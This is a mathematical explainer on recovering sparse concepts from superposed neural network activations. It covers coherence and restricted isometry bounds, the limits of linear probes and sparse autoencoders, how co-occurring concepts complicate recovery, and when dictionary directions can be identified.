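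A dictionary can fail the condition and still allow unique recovery. The random dictionary fails it at 6 active concepts, but every x remains unique up to 2,048. For the mutually unbiased bases, the condition is nearly exact. Kerdock's construction can include both the standard basis and the Walsh basis, in which every direction has only entries of 1/64 and −1/64. Some set of 64 directions from one basis has exactly the same sum as some set of 64 from the other, so no decoder can tell an input with the first 64 concepts active from an input with the other 64 active. The mutually unbiased bases therefore have a much lower limit on unique recovery than the random dictionary, even though their worst overlap is smaller.

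### Searching for a sparse explanation

The restricted isometry property describes whole groups of directions instead of pairs. A dictionary has this property for k concepts, with constant δ between 0 and 1, if

(1 − δ)|z|² ≤ |Az|² ≤ (1 + δ)|z|²

for every z with at most k nonzero entries. In other words, adding up the directions of any k concepts nearly preserves the length of the list of strengths. If the property holds for 2k concepts, it applies to the difference between any two lists with k active concepts each. Lists that are far apart then give activations that are far apart, so a little noise causes only a little error.

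The property also makes an efficient decoder work. Basis pursuit finds the strengths z that satisfy Az = x and have the smallest sum of absolute values. This is a linear program, which computers can solve without trying every support.

The example in the first section has three directions, a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and a₃ = (0, 1). If only concept 2 is active, at strength 1, then x = (0.6, 0.8). Concepts 1 and 3 at strengths 0.6 and 0.8 would give the same x, but their absolute strengths sum to 1.4 instead of 1, so basis pursuit returns concept 2. It also recovers concept 1 or concept 3 when only that concept is active, although no set of linear probes can separate the three. Basis pursuit can fail when two concepts are active. If concepts 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, it returns concept 2 at strength 1.25 and concept 1 at 0.25, because those strengths sum to 1.5 instead of 2.

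*Random Subdictionaries and Coherence Conditions for Sparse Signal Recovery* (Barg, Mazumdar and Wang, 2013) summarises the general guarantees. Basis pursuit is accurate and stable if the restricted isometry property holds for 2k concepts with δ = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Random dictionaries have this property with high probability when n is of order k log(N/k), and any decoder with the same kind of error guarantee needs at least that order of dimensions. If the constant omitted from this formula were 2, the 4,096-dimensional layer could support about 400 active concepts.

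Proving the property for a particular dictionary is much harder. A dictionary with coherence μ has the property with δ = (k − 1)μ, but this bound again only works for k up to order √n, as Satake and Gu (2020) explain in *On Compressed Sensing Matrices Breaking the Square-Root Bottleneck*. *Explicit restricted isometries* (2026) exceeds this limit by constructing dictionaries in which k grows almost as fast as n^(2/3). It attributes the bottleneck to Gershgorin's theorem, which, like the proof above, bounds the combined effect of many overlaps by adding their absolute values. Nobody designs a trained network's dictionary, so whether it has the property is an empirical question.

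### What one fixed linear map can read

A linear probe uses the same weights whatever else is active, so it cannot search for the combination of concepts that explains an activation. Garg and colleagues calculated the smallest number of dimensions, n, at which some dictionary A and some matrix of linear probes B give every concept's strength to within ε, on every input with at most k active concepts and strengths between −1 and 1. They choose A and B together, so the result describes the best possible network, not a typical one.

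Their upper bound on the number of dimensions needed, n, is of order k² log N for a fixed error ε. To prove it, they set each entry of A to 1/√n or −1/√n at random and use each direction as its own probe. If every overlap between two directions is below ε/k, k active concepts cause a total interference below ε. Random directions have overlaps this small once n is about 4k² ln N/ε², so n grows with the square of k. For N = 65,536 and ε = 0.5, the formula gives about 4,400 dimensions for 5 active concepts and about 180,000 for 32.

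Their lower bound says that n must be at least of order

(k²/log k) · log(N/k)

whenever ε > √5 · k^1.5/√N. With 65,536 concepts and ε = 0.5, this condition holds up to k = 14. The two bounds differ only by logarithmic factors, so linear reading needs a number of dimensions that grows almost as k², while basis pursuit needs one that grows almost as k.

Since the directions themselves may lie close together, the proof of the lower bound works with the interference matrix M = BᵀA. It assumes that n is too small:

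1. Any part of M has rank at most n. By Alon's theorem, that is too low for all the interference within a group of N/(4k + 1) concepts to be small, so every such group must contain two concepts, one of which interferes with the other by more than ε/k. For k = 5 in the example, these groups have about 3,120 concepts.
2. Draw a graph with one point per concept, and connect two points if either concept interferes with the other by more than ε/k. No group of N/(4k + 1) points is free of connections. Turán's theorem, which limits how many connections a graph can lack without containing such a group, then gives a minimum number of connections.
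3. That minimum is so high that some probe must receive interference above ε/k from at least 2k concepts.
4. By the pigeonhole principle, at least k of these 2k interference terms have the same sign. When those k concepts are active together at strength 1, their interference adds up to more than ε, which contradicts the assumed accuracy.

The theorem leaves a constant unspecified, so it gives no number for a particular layer. A cruder argument does. In the layer with 4,096 dimensions, if every probe reads its own concept as 1, some probe has squared interference terms that sum to at least 15. To keep its error below 0.5 on every input, its k largest terms must sum to less than 0.5 in absolute value. The squares of those k terms then sum to less than 0.25, and every other term is below 0.5/k. Therefore

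15 < 0.25 + 65,536 × 0.25/k²

which fails for any k above 33. No choice of directions and probes can do better. The mutually unbiased bases come very close, because 31 active concepts cause an interference of at most 31/64, or 0.48.

Many concepts are either present or absent, so a probe may only need to give a higher reading when its concept is present. Garg and colleagues show that this easier task has the same lower bound. After rescaling, a concept active alone gives a reading of 1, so its threshold must be below 1. If k other concepts each interfere by more than 1/k, together they push the reading above the threshold even when the concept is absent. The theorem is stated for k < √N, but its proof applies Alon's theorem to groups of N/(4k + 1) concepts, which requires k²(4k + 1) < N, or k ≤ 25 in the example.

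Adding a bias and a ReLU to the probe doesn't solve the problem either. Neither operation can reverse the order of two readings, so if an input without the concept gives a higher linear reading than an input with it, the error remains. A ReLU can still make individual readings more accurate. For the three directions at 120 degrees, Shi and colleagues show that a single active concept gives readings of 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and the ReLU sets the two wrong readings to zero.

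### Typical inputs

The worst case requires k concepts that all overlap with the same probe with the same sign. If the choice of active concepts is unrelated to the geometry, most of their interference cancels. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, calculates how much this cancellation helps when the directions are random and each serves as its own probe.

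If k concepts are active at strength 1, the interference on another concept is a sum of k random overlaps. In n dimensions, each overlap has mean zero and variance 1/n, so the sum has a standard deviation of √(k/n). This is √k times the typical overlap, while the worst-case limit is k times the largest overlap. With 32 active concepts in 4,096 dimensions, the typical interference is √32/64, or about 0.09. The largest overlap between random directions is about 0.10, so the worst-case limit is about 32 × 0.10 = 3.2.

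Vompa then asks for all N readings to be accurate on the same input. For a support chosen before the directions are drawn, and without noise, every error stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

n ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2N/δ)

For 32 active concepts, ε = 0.5 and an allowed failure probability of δ = 0.01, this comes to about 4,200 dimensions, compared with about 180,000 for the random construction that has to work on every support.

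The worst case has an extra factor of k because the guarantee must hold for every support, meaning every set of k concepts that could be active together. There are roughly (N/k)^k supports, so to rule out failure on every one, the probability of failure on each must be below roughly (k/N)^k. This adds a term of order k log(N/k) to the logarithm, which turns a requirement proportional to k into one proportional to k².

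The guarantee holds for any one support with high probability over the random choice of directions, but it doesn't ensure that a single dictionary works on all supports. A typical random dictionary will fail on a small share of them, and the theorem doesn't rule out that those are the supports that occur most often in real data. Vompa's numerical tests don't cover this case, because they draw the active concepts uniformly at random. In those tests, which used up to 4,096 concepts in 64 to 512 dimensions, a normal approximation to the interference predicted the failure rate well when failures were rare.

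Decoders that search for a sparse explanation also have typical-case guarantees. Barg and colleagues require the dictionary to nearly preserve lengths for most supports, rather than all. They prove that basis pursuit works for k above √n in several explicit dictionaries if the support and the signs of the strengths are uniformly random. One family of these dictionaries comes from Delsarte–Goethals codes, which generalise the Kerdock codes, and needs n of order k times the cube of a logarithm. Collisions like the one between two sets of 64 concepts still exist in such dictionaries, but a random support is very unlikely to hit one.

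The table gives the results for the layer with 4,096 dimensions and 65,536 concepts. The linear readings allow an error of up to 0.5 when strengths are at most 1.

| Requirement | Directions | Active concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Unique x without noise | random | up to 2,048 |
| Unique x, guaranteed by coherence | random | 5 |
| Unique x, guaranteed by coherence | 16 mutually unbiased bases | 32 |
| All linear readings accurate on every input | random | about 5 |
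| All linear readings accurate on every input | 16 mutually unbiased bases | 31 |
| All linear readings accurate on every input | any | at most 33 |
| All linear readings accurate with 99% probability | random | 31 |
| One given linear reading accurate with 99% probability | random | about 150 |

At this size, random directions on typical inputs allow about as many active concepts as the best possible arrangement allows in the worst case. The difference between k and k² matters more in wider layers. With four times as many dimensions and concepts, the typical-case formula allows about 115 active concepts, while the worst-case limit only doubles to about 66.

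### Probes and sparse autoencoders in practice

Someone probing for one concept needs only one accurate reading, so the last row of the table is the most relevant. But 99% accuracy can be poor for a rare concept. If 150 of 65,536 concepts are active on each input, the average concept is active on 0.23% of inputs. An inactive concept gives a reading above 0.5 on about 0.45% of inputs, so roughly two in three detections are false. With 32 active concepts, false detections almost disappear.

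Concepts are harder to read apart when their strengths differ. Suppose 32 concepts are active at strength 1 and a probe looks for another concept whose usual strength is 0.2. The interference still has a standard deviation of 0.09. With the threshold at 0.1, halfway between zero and the concept's usual strength, the probe falsely detects the concept on about 13% of the inputs that lack it. The variance of the interference depends on the squares of the active concepts' strengths, so one concept at strength 10 adds as much variance as a hundred at strength 1.

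The encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder also reads x in one step. It multiplies x by a matrix, adds a bias, and then either applies a ReLU or keeps only the k largest values (TopK). The lower bound of Garg and colleagues applies directly to the ReLU version but doesn't strictly cover TopK, because TopK's cut-off depends on the input. Vompa nevertheless treats both as linear readers, since each latent's value still comes from a single inner product.

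An encoder can avoid this limit by working in several steps, subtracting what it has already explained before reading the rest. Vompa compared two such encoders with a TopK encoder on activations from the language model Qwen3-4B and the image model CLIP, with 32 active latents allowed. One uses matching pursuit, which picks one latent at a time. The other, IHT-SAE, revises all its estimates at each step and keeps the 32 largest. On CLIP, 32 steps of matching pursuit raised the share of variance explained from 70% to 76%, and 16 steps of IHT-SAE did almost as well.

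On Qwen3-4B, all the encoders explained about 99.9% of the variance, but replacing the original activations with their reconstructions increased the model's prediction loss by different amounts: 0.100 for TopK, 0.041 for matching pursuit, and 0.132 for 16 steps of IHT-SAE. Matching pursuit and IHT-SAE used the same amount of computation, so extra computation alone doesn't explain matching pursuit's improvement over TopK. Vompa suggests that matching pursuit suits language models because a few of their latents are far stronger than the others, and it removes the strong ones first. This fits the calculation for unequal strengths. However, the true concepts in Qwen3-4B are unknown, so a better reconstruction doesn't prove that the encoder found them.

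When many concepts are active, a failed probe or a missing latent is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent from x, because interference may be hiding it from a one-step reader. The network's later layers are not limited to one step, and Vompa notes that transformers can carry out iterative sparse decoding. Whether trained language models do so is unknown.

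## What changes when the active concepts are not a random draw?

A guarantee that covers every possible set of active concepts still holds when concepts co-occur. But the guarantees that allow the largest number of active concepts hold for most sets rather than all, and they usually assume that every set of a given size is equally likely. Concepts that tend to appear together, such as Paris and France, violate that assumption. How much this matters depends on whether their directions also overlap.

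In a small example with the three directions used earlier, a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and a₃ = (0, 1), exactly two of the three concepts are active, with positive strengths. Basis pursuit, which finds the strengths that reproduce the input with the smallest sum of absolute values, always recovers the pair 1 and 2 and the pair 2 and 3. It never recovers the pair 1 and 3, because a₂ lies between a₁ and a₃, and using it for part of their sum gives a smaller total. With the same dictionary and decoder, basis pursuit is right on two thirds of inputs if the three pairs are equally common, on none if concepts 1 and 3 always appear together, and on all of them if concepts 1 and 3 never do.

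### Guarantees for most supports

The coherence condition and the restricted isometry property both cover every support of up to k concepts, so they apply no matter which supports are most common in the data. Numerical tests can be less general. One in the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) uses 100 concepts and picks each support uniformly at random, so it measures average performance only under that distribution.

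Theorems that hold for most supports also count all supports of the same size equally. In *On the Conditioning of Random Subdictionaries*, Tropp proved that in tight frames with a coherence of about 1/√n, most sets of k directions are far from linearly dependent for k up to order n/log n. The coherence argument covers every set, but only for k up to order √n.

Tropp's average-case bound grows faster with the layer's width than the simple coherence bound, but with the constant of about 12 from his proof, it overtakes the coherence bound only at around a million dimensions. For the 16 mutually unbiased bases in 4,096 dimensions, the average-case bound works for up to 11 active concepts, while the coherence bound shows that every set of 64 directions is linearly independent.

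Candès and Plan (2009), in *Near-ideal model selection by ℓ1 minimization*, analysed the lasso, a version of basis pursuit that tolerates noise. They assume that the support is uniformly random, that each active strength is positive or negative with equal probability, and that the coherence is below a constant divided by log N. Under these assumptions, for a tight frame and k up to order n/log N, the lasso's squared error in reconstructing the noise-free activations is within a factor of order log N of the error achievable if the support were known in advance.

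Barg and colleagues use the same random supports and signs for basis pursuit, but they allow coherence as large as order k^(−1/4), up to logarithms, if the average squared overlap is small. *Restricted isometry property of random subdictionaries* (2015) reduces the number of dimensions needed for most sets of k directions to nearly preserve lengths. For many explicit dictionaries, that number is of order k. Neither result identifies which sets fail.

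Candès and Plan give an example of a set of active concepts that the lasso fails to recover. Their signal has 256 entries, and the dictionary contains 256 single spikes and 255 waves, with a coherence of only 0.09. They left out the constant wave and used the lasso to reconstruct a constant signal. Sixteen evenly spaced spikes and eight waves add up to this signal exactly, but the lasso activates all 256 spikes and no waves. With the penalty used in their theorems and low enough noise, the expected squared error is about 13,000 times the noise variance, compared with 24 times when the 24 active elements are known in advance.

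A uniform draw would produce this particular set of 24 with a probability of about 10⁻⁴¹, yet a constant is among the most ordinary signals. Candès and Plan acknowledge that real supports have structure; in images, for example, the large coefficients tend to be at low frequencies. They expect similar theorems to hold for other models of the support, and they recommend building knowledge of its structure into the decoder.

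As with Vompa's guarantee, the rare failures could therefore be the sets that are common in real data. There are about 10¹¹⁹ ways to choose 32 concepts from 65,536, so a decoder that fails on one set in a million still fails on about 10¹¹³ sets. That is far more than a trillion texts could contain, which is at most 10¹² different sets.

### Unequal frequencies

The easiest assumption to relax is that all concepts are equally common. Ruetz and Schnass (2020), in *Submatrices with non-uniformly selected random supports and insights into sparse approximation*, give each concept j its own probability pⱼ of being active. Each concept is active independently of the others, and the probabilities sum to k, so k concepts are active on average. A second version of the model keeps only the draws with exactly k active concepts, which at most doubles the probability of failure in their bounds.

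The quantity that matters most in their results is a weighted sum of squared overlaps. For concept i it is

sum of pⱼ(aᵢ·aⱼ)² over all j ≠ i

If active strengths are 1 or −1 with random signs, this sum is the variance of the interference when aᵢ is its own probe. Ruetz and Schnass prove that basis pursuit, orthogonal matching pursuit and simple thresholding all find the support with high probability if the sum is small for every concept and the coherence is low. Basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit also need a condition on the weighted overlaps as a whole. The proof for orthogonal matching pursuit doesn't need random signs, which is useful because many concepts, such as mentions of Paris, have no natural negative strength.

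A frequent concept therefore needs a direction with less overlap than a rare one does. In the layer with 4,096 dimensions, 65,536 random directions and 32 active concepts, the weighted sum is about 0.008 if all concepts are equally common. If concept i also has ten related concepts whose directions have a cosine of 0.5 with its own, the sum depends on how often they are active. It rises only to 0.009 if each is active on 0.05% of inputs, like every other concept, but to 0.26 if each is active on 10%.

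Ruetz and Schnass tested this with image patches and two ways of compressing them from 4,096 numbers to 512. The first gave a coherence of 0.89 and the second 0.98, so the first should work better if coherence is a good guide. The largest weighted overlap, the square root of the sum above, was 3.80 for the first and 0.84 for the second. Basis pursuit had a mean squared error of 0.18 with the first and 0.06 with the second, so the weighted overlap was the better guide in this case, though this is a single comparison on signals that are only approximately sparse.

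Knowing how often each concept occurs also changes which probe is best. Ruetz and Schnass minimise the total weighted interference while keeping each probe's reading of its own concept at 1. In the three-direction example, if concepts 2 and 3 are equally common, the probe for concept 1 is (1, −0.29). It picks up 0.37 from concept 2 and −0.29 from concept 3. If concept 2 is ten times as common as concept 3, the probe becomes (1, −0.65), and these readings change to 0.08 and −0.65. The new probe has less interference on average because it nearly removes the common concept, but it has more interference on inputs with concept 3.

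These theorems also describe how things scale and give no usable number for a layer of 4,096 dimensions. The stated condition for basis pursuit to succeed 99% of the time with 65,536 concepts is a coherence below 0.012. No dictionary of that size can meet this condition, because the Welch bound puts its coherence at 0.0151 or higher.

### Pairs that exclude or attract each other

A model in which each concept is active independently of the others leaves out any tendency to co-occur. Fixing the number of active concepts adds a weak dependence, because each active concept leaves one fewer place for the others. Ruetz and Schnass (2022), in *Bounds for matrices of inclusion probabilities in rejective sampling*, show that the effect of this dependence between pairs can be bounded using only how often each concept is active. But this model cannot make two particular concepts occur together more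 often than they would by chance.

Schnass (2026), in *Conditioning of incoherent sub-dictionaries sampled from a coherent dictionary*, allows a strong dependence of the opposite kind. Her dictionaries may contain nearly parallel directions, as large dictionaries for images and sound do. She again draws a support by switching each direction on independently, but rejects it if any two of its directions overlap by more than a chosen limit. With high probability, the accepted supports are far from linearly dependent, as long as their expected size is at most of order n/log N. Without this rejection step, most supports from such a dictionary would contain an overlapping pair, whether they were drawn uniformly or according to natural frequencies.

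The theorem assumes that overlapping concepts never appear together. Its conclusion also covers only reading the concepts' strengths once we know which are active, and leaves open whether we can tell from x which concepts are active. Suppose two directions have a cosine of 0.99 and exactly one of the concepts is active, at strength 1. If we know which one, the other causes no interference. If we don't, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate, even the best decoder picks the wrong one 24% of the time.

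Trained networks often have the opposite arrangement, in which concepts that appear together have overlapping directions. Suppose each of the ten rare relatives of concept i is active on half of the inputs that contain concept i. Their overall frequency is still 0.05%, so the weighted sum of Ruetz and Schnass is still 0.009. But on inputs that contain concept i, the same sum with the correct probabilities is about 1.26, or 140 times as large. If all strengths are 1 and the overlaps are positive, the relatives add 2.5 on average to a reading that should be 1.

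None of these theorems covers that case. They also don't cover one-way dependence, where Paris rarely appears without France but France often appears without Paris, overlapping groups of concepts, or concepts whose strengths rise and fall together. For such data, one can use guarantees that hold for every possible set of active concepts, which allow far fewer concepts to be active at once, or examine the particular concepts that appear together.

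### The distance to the other active directions

There is an exact answer for a particular support, meaning a particular set of active concepts. Suppose we know this set and only want to measure the concepts' strengths, with noise of variance σ² in each coordinate. We want an unbiased reading of concept i, meaning one that is right on average whatever the strengths are.

A linear probe b is unbiased if b·aᵢ = 1 and b·aⱼ = 0 for every other active concept j. Split aᵢ into a part s that lies in the span of the other active directions and a part r that is perpendicular to them. Because b is perpendicular to that span, b·s = 0, so b·r must be 1. The shortest vector with this property is r/|r|², which has length 1/|r|. The noise in a reading has variance σ²|b|², so the smallest possible error variance is

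σ²/|r|²

where |r| is the distance from aᵢ to the span of the other active directions. If the noise is Gaussian, no unbiased nonlinear decoder can do better.

For two active concepts whose directions have cosine c, the squared distance is 1 − c².

| Cosine | Error variance, relative to σ² | Standard deviation of the reading if σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 1.56 | 0.13 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 0.32 |
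| 0.99 | 50.3 | 0.71 |

When the directions of two concepts have a cosine of 0.99, a concept with strength 1 often gets a reading close to 0, even though the decoder is given the information that the concept is active. This added error arises only when both concepts are active, so among pairs whose directions overlap equally, it occurs more often in pairs that co-occur more often.

With several companions, the penalty depends on their cosines with one another as well as with concept i. Ten companions that all have a cosine of 0.5 with concept i and with one another multiply the variance by only 1.83, because their directions largely overlap. Three mutually perpendicular companions that each have a cosine of 0.57 with concept i multiply it by 40, because together they nearly reproduce aᵢ, even though no pairwise cosine exceeds 0.57.

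A reconstruction of x can be accurate even when the estimated strengths are not. Candès and Plan point out that, with a known support of k independent directions, the expected squared error in reconstructing the noise-free activations is kσ², however much the directions overlap. For the pair with cosine 0.99, this is 2σ², while each strength has an error variance of 50.3σ². The errors in the two strengths almost cancel in the reconstruction. The sum of the strengths has a variance of only about 1.0σ², while their difference has a variance of 200σ². With σ = 0.1, we know the sum to within about 0.1 and the difference to within about 1.4.

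### When the distance is zero

If aᵢ lies in the span of the other active directions, its distance from that span is zero and no unbiased reading exists. Tropp requires the active directions to be linearly independent for the whole problem, since otherwise many different combinations of strengths produce the same x.

The simplest case is the earlier example of three directions at 120 degrees, where x = 0 both when all three concepts are active at equal strength and when none is active. More generally, adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves x unchanged, so x determines the differences between the strengths but not their common level. With the nearly parallel pair, by contrast, the sum of the strengths can be recovered from x, but their difference is hard to read.

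How much this collision matters depends on how often the three concepts are active together. If each is active on 5% of inputs independently of the others, all three are active together on about one input in 8,000, so guessing "none" whenever x = 0 is almost always right. If they are always active together, still on 5% of inputs, x is 0 on every input, and every decoder must give the same answer whether all three concepts are active or none are. A decoder that always answers "none" is right 95% of the time but never detects any of the concepts. If the group is active on half of the inputs, the best possible accuracy is 50%.

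### Reading a group instead of its members

If concepts always fire in known groups, a structure called block sparsity, a decoder can look for active groups instead of individual concepts. It can score a group by projecting x onto the span of its members' directions and measuring the projection's length. This score depends on the directions only through their span, so two nearly parallel members don't degrade it. In the pair with cosine 0.99, both concepts at strength 1 give a vector of length about 2, which is easy to detect when σ = 0.1. The decoder can report that the group is active even if it cannot tell which member is stronger.

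Groups also greatly reduce the number of possible supports. If 65,536 concepts come in 8,192 groups of eight, there are about 2 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose four active groups, compared with about 10¹¹⁹ ways to choose 32 individual concepts. *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals* (2009) defines a coherence that measures the overlap between groups, adjusted for their size, and proves that it never exceeds the ordinary coherence.

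*Conditioning of Random Block Subdictionaries with Applications to Block-Sparse Recovery and Regression* (Bajwa, Duarte and Calderbank, 2013) extends Tropp's average-case result to groups of concepts. For suitable dictionaries, most choices of groups give a well-behaved set of directions, as long as the total number of active concepts is at most of order n/log N. The overlap within a group must stay below a constant, however many groups are active. In the paper's experiments, recovery depended mostly on the dictionary's spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a list of strengths, and hardly at all on the overlaps between individual directions.

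The spectral norm grows when all the directions share a common component. For 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions, its square is at least 16, and a tight frame attains this minimum. If the average pairwise cosine is 0.01, the square is at least 656, and the theorem of Candès and Plan then allows 41 times fewer active concepts.

The result for groups allows complete dependence within each group, but it still assumes that the active groups are chosen uniformly at random. Real data may not form clean groups. Peleg, Eldar and Elad (2010), in *Exploiting Statistical Dependencies in Sparse Representations for Signal Recovery*, checked this on 100,000 patches of natural images, using 256 wave patterns in 64 dimensions. If two patterns belonged to the same group, each would nearly always be active when the other was, but this was false for most pairs. Independence was a reasonable approximation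 for many pairs, but some pairs interacted strongly, and patterns varied widely in how often they were active.

These supports are estimates from orthogonal matching pursuit. The method may pick only one of two overlapping patterns, which would make them look less dependent than they are. Still, the results make it hard to defend assuming equal frequencies, independence or clean groups for that dictionary. Paris and France would also fail the group test, because France often appears without Paris.

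### Inferring a concept from its companion

An unbiased reading ignores how common each combination of concepts is. A decoder that uses this information can be more accurate on average. Peleg and colleagues describe the supports with a Boltzmann machine, a probability model in which each concept has a bias and each pair has a weight. With Sᵢ = 1 for an active concept and −1 for an inactive one, the probability of a support is proportional to

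exp(sum of bᵢSᵢ over all i + sum of WᵢⱼSᵢSⱼ over all pairs)

where bᵢ is the bias of concept i (a number here, not a probe). A positive weight Wᵢⱼ makes it more likely that concepts i and j agree. The decoder looks for a support that is both probable under this model and consistent with x. An exact search is too expensive in general, so Peleg and colleagues build the support greedily. They also give an exact method for dictionaries with perpendicular directions and a simple pattern of dependence.

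Such a decoder partly infers a concept from another that co-occurs with it. Suppose the earlier two concepts, each active on half of the inputs and in agreement on 90% of them, have perpendicular directions. Suppose also that the reading of concept 2 is perfect, but the reading of concept 1 has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best rule that ignores co-occurrence is to call concept 1 active when its reading is above 0.5, which is wrong on 15.9% of inputs.

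If concept 2 is active, concept 1 is nine times as likely to be active as not. Taking these odds into account lowers the best threshold for the reading from 0.5 to −0.05. If concept 2 is inactive, the threshold rises to 1.05. The table compares the error rates for concept 1 under three rules.

| Rule for concept 1 | All inputs | Concepts agree | Concepts disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reading only | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
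| Both readings and the co-occurrence rate | 7.0% | 1.8% | 53.9% |
| Copy concept 2 | 10% | 0% | 100% |

The combined rule has less than half the overall error of the first rule, but it is wrong more than half the time on inputs where only one of the two concepts is active. Copying concept 2 also has a lower overall error than the first rule, although it uses no evidence about concept 1. High accuracy on ordinary data therefore does not prove that a decoder has isolated a concept. The error rate on inputs where only one of the concepts is active is much more informative, but these make up only a tenth of the inputs here.

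Ordinary linear probes do the same thing when trained to minimise the average squared error. If both readings in this example have noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best linear probe for concept 1, after subtracting the averages, is (0.40, 0.24), so concept 2 gets more than half as much weight as concept 1. Without noise, the probe would be (1, 0). Concept 2 gets weight only because the reading of concept 1 is imperfect, and interference from other concepts can have the same effect as noise.

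The networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on Wikipedia text have this kind of inference built into their directions. For example, "December" adds to the reading of "Christmas". Prieto and colleagues note that the interference matches the correct answer less well when the correlations in new data differ from those in the training data. This can also happen on a single input, such as one that mentions December but not Christmas, even if the overall correlations have not changed.

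## When can the directions of co-occurring concepts be found from activations alone?

Activations alone can determine the directions of concepts that usually appear together if each concept sometimes appears without each of the others and the concepts' strengths vary enough. If Paris never appears without France, the activations determine the direction of France but leave a range of possible directions for Paris.

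Both the dictionary A and the strengths z are now unknown, so we can find the directions only up to order and length, and up to sign if strengths can be negative.

### Two concepts that always appear together

Suppose that concepts 1 and 2 are only ever active together, and that concept 2 is always twice as strong. Then

x = z₁a₁ + 2z₁a₂ = z₁(a₁ + 2a₂)

The activations all lie on one line, so they determine only the combined direction a₁ + 2a₂. Any other vectors d₁ and d₂ with d₁ + 2d₂ = a₁ + 2a₂ fit equally well, as does a single concept with direction a₁ + 2a₂. No method can distinguish these cases from activations alone, because the activations are identical in all of them.

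If the two strengths vary separately, the activations spread over the plane that contains a₁ and a₂. We can find this plane, but sparsity alone doesn't fix the axes within it. For example,

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = ½(z₁ + z₂)(a₁ + a₂) + ½(z₂ − z₁)(a₂ − a₁)

so the sum and the difference of the two directions reproduce every activation, and they also use two concepts per input. The same holds for any other two independent directions in the plane.

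Further assumptions about the strengths can determine the directions. If the strengths are statistically independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, a method called independent component analysis finds both directions. For instance, two independent strengths that are uniform between 0 and 1 produce activations that fill a parallelogram with sides parallel to a₁ and a₂. If the strengths are instead independent Gaussians with mean zero and equal variance, the directions can't be identified from the activations alone, because rotating the strengths leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

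Requiring strengths to be non-negative helps less. It rules out the sum and difference above, since z₂ − z₁ is sometimes negative, but it allows any pair of directions with all the activations in the wedge between them. If the ratio of the strengths takes every positive value, the narrowest such wedge has edges a₁ and a₂. If both strengths stay between 0.5 and 1, its edges are a₁ + ½a₂ and ½a₁ + a₂, which are both blends of a₁ and a₂.

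### Supports that single out each concept

Without assumptions like these, separating two concepts requires inputs that contain one and not the other. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, state this as the singleton intersection property, which requires each concept to be the only one common to all the supports that contain it.

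Suppose the concepts Paris, France and wine have linearly independent directions, and the supports are {Paris, France}, {France, wine} and {wine, Paris}. Activations from each support fill a plane. The first two supports both contain France, so their planes intersect in the line through France's direction. The other two pairs of planes intersect in the lines through the directions of wine and Paris, so this collection of supports has the property.

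If the support {wine, Paris} never occurs, the first two planes still intersect along France's direction. But Paris now appears only with France, so the concepts common to all its supports are Paris and France. We know only that Paris's direction lies somewhere in the first plane and that wine's lies somewhere in the second. The collection fails the test even though France often appears without Paris, so one-way dependence is enough to cause failure.

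The theorem of Garfinkle and Hillar has three hypotheses:

- Every support in the collection has k concepts, every concept belongs to the same number r of supports, and the collection has the singleton intersection property.
- For any two supports in the collection, the directions of all the concepts in either one are linearly independent.
- For each support, the data contain more than (k − 1) times the number of ways to choose k concepts from N, and the strengths are in general position, meaning that any k of the lists of strengths are linearly independent.

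If another dictionary of N directions reproduces every activation to within a small enough error ε, using at most k directions for each activation, then by the theorem its directions match the true ones to within a constant times ε, after reordering and rescaling. This holds even if the other dictionary has no special structure.

The proof uses the third hypothesis to apply the pigeonhole principle. With that many activations from one support, at least k of them must use the same k directions of the other dictionary, so those directions span nearly the same subspace as the true ones. Intersecting these subspaces then isolates single directions, as with the planes above.

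The theorem also covers dictionaries that are too large. If the other dictionary has m directions, with m above N but below Nr/(r − 1), it contains at least N − (r − 1)(m − N) of the true ones. When each concept belongs to two supports (r = 2), the dictionary misses at most one true direction for each extra direction it has.

Very few supports can be enough for the singleton intersection property. For example, 65,536 concepts can form a 256 × 256 grid whose rows and columns are the supports. Each concept is the only one common to its row and its column, so these 512 supports have the property, even though two concepts in the same row share one of the two supports that each belongs to. But with 65,536 concepts and 32 active, the theorem's third hypothesis requires about 10¹²⁰ activations per support. Garfinkle and Hillar report that, in simulations with small collections, a small fraction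 of the required number was nearly always enough.

Finding the directions doesn't guarantee that we can recover the concepts' strengths from x. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example with six concepts in five dimensions, where the first five directions are perpendicular and a₆ = a₁ + a₃ + a₅. The supports are neighbouring pairs in a ring, from {1, 2} round to {6, 1}. The theorem applies, so the data determine all six directions. But concepts 1 and 3, both at strength 1, give the same x as concept 6 at strength 1 and concept 5 at strength −1. This causes no ambiguity in the original data, because concepts 1 and 3 never appear together, but it would in new data where they did.

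Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder can be replaced by another that reconstructs the activations just as accurately but reports different active concepts on some inputs. Two sparse autoencoders could therefore have identical directions but report different concepts for the same input. To rule this out, Nelson and colleagues take each pair of supports (sets of concepts that are active together in the data) and require the dictionary to nearly preserve lengths for the concepts in either set. This condition is much easier to check than the usual restricted isometry property, which also covers combinations that never arise from the data.

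### When the strengths take too few values

Concepts can appear in every possible pair and still have more than one dictionary. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan (2018), in *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports*, show this with four perpendicular directions a₁ to a₄, each of length 1. Exactly two of the four concepts are active on each input, all six pairs are equally common, and each active strength is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The alternative dictionary is

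d₁ = ½(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄)

d₂ = ½(a₁ + a₂ − a₃ − a₄)

d₃ = ½(a₁ − a₂ − a₃ + a₄)

d₄ = ½(a₁ − a₂ + a₃ − a₄)

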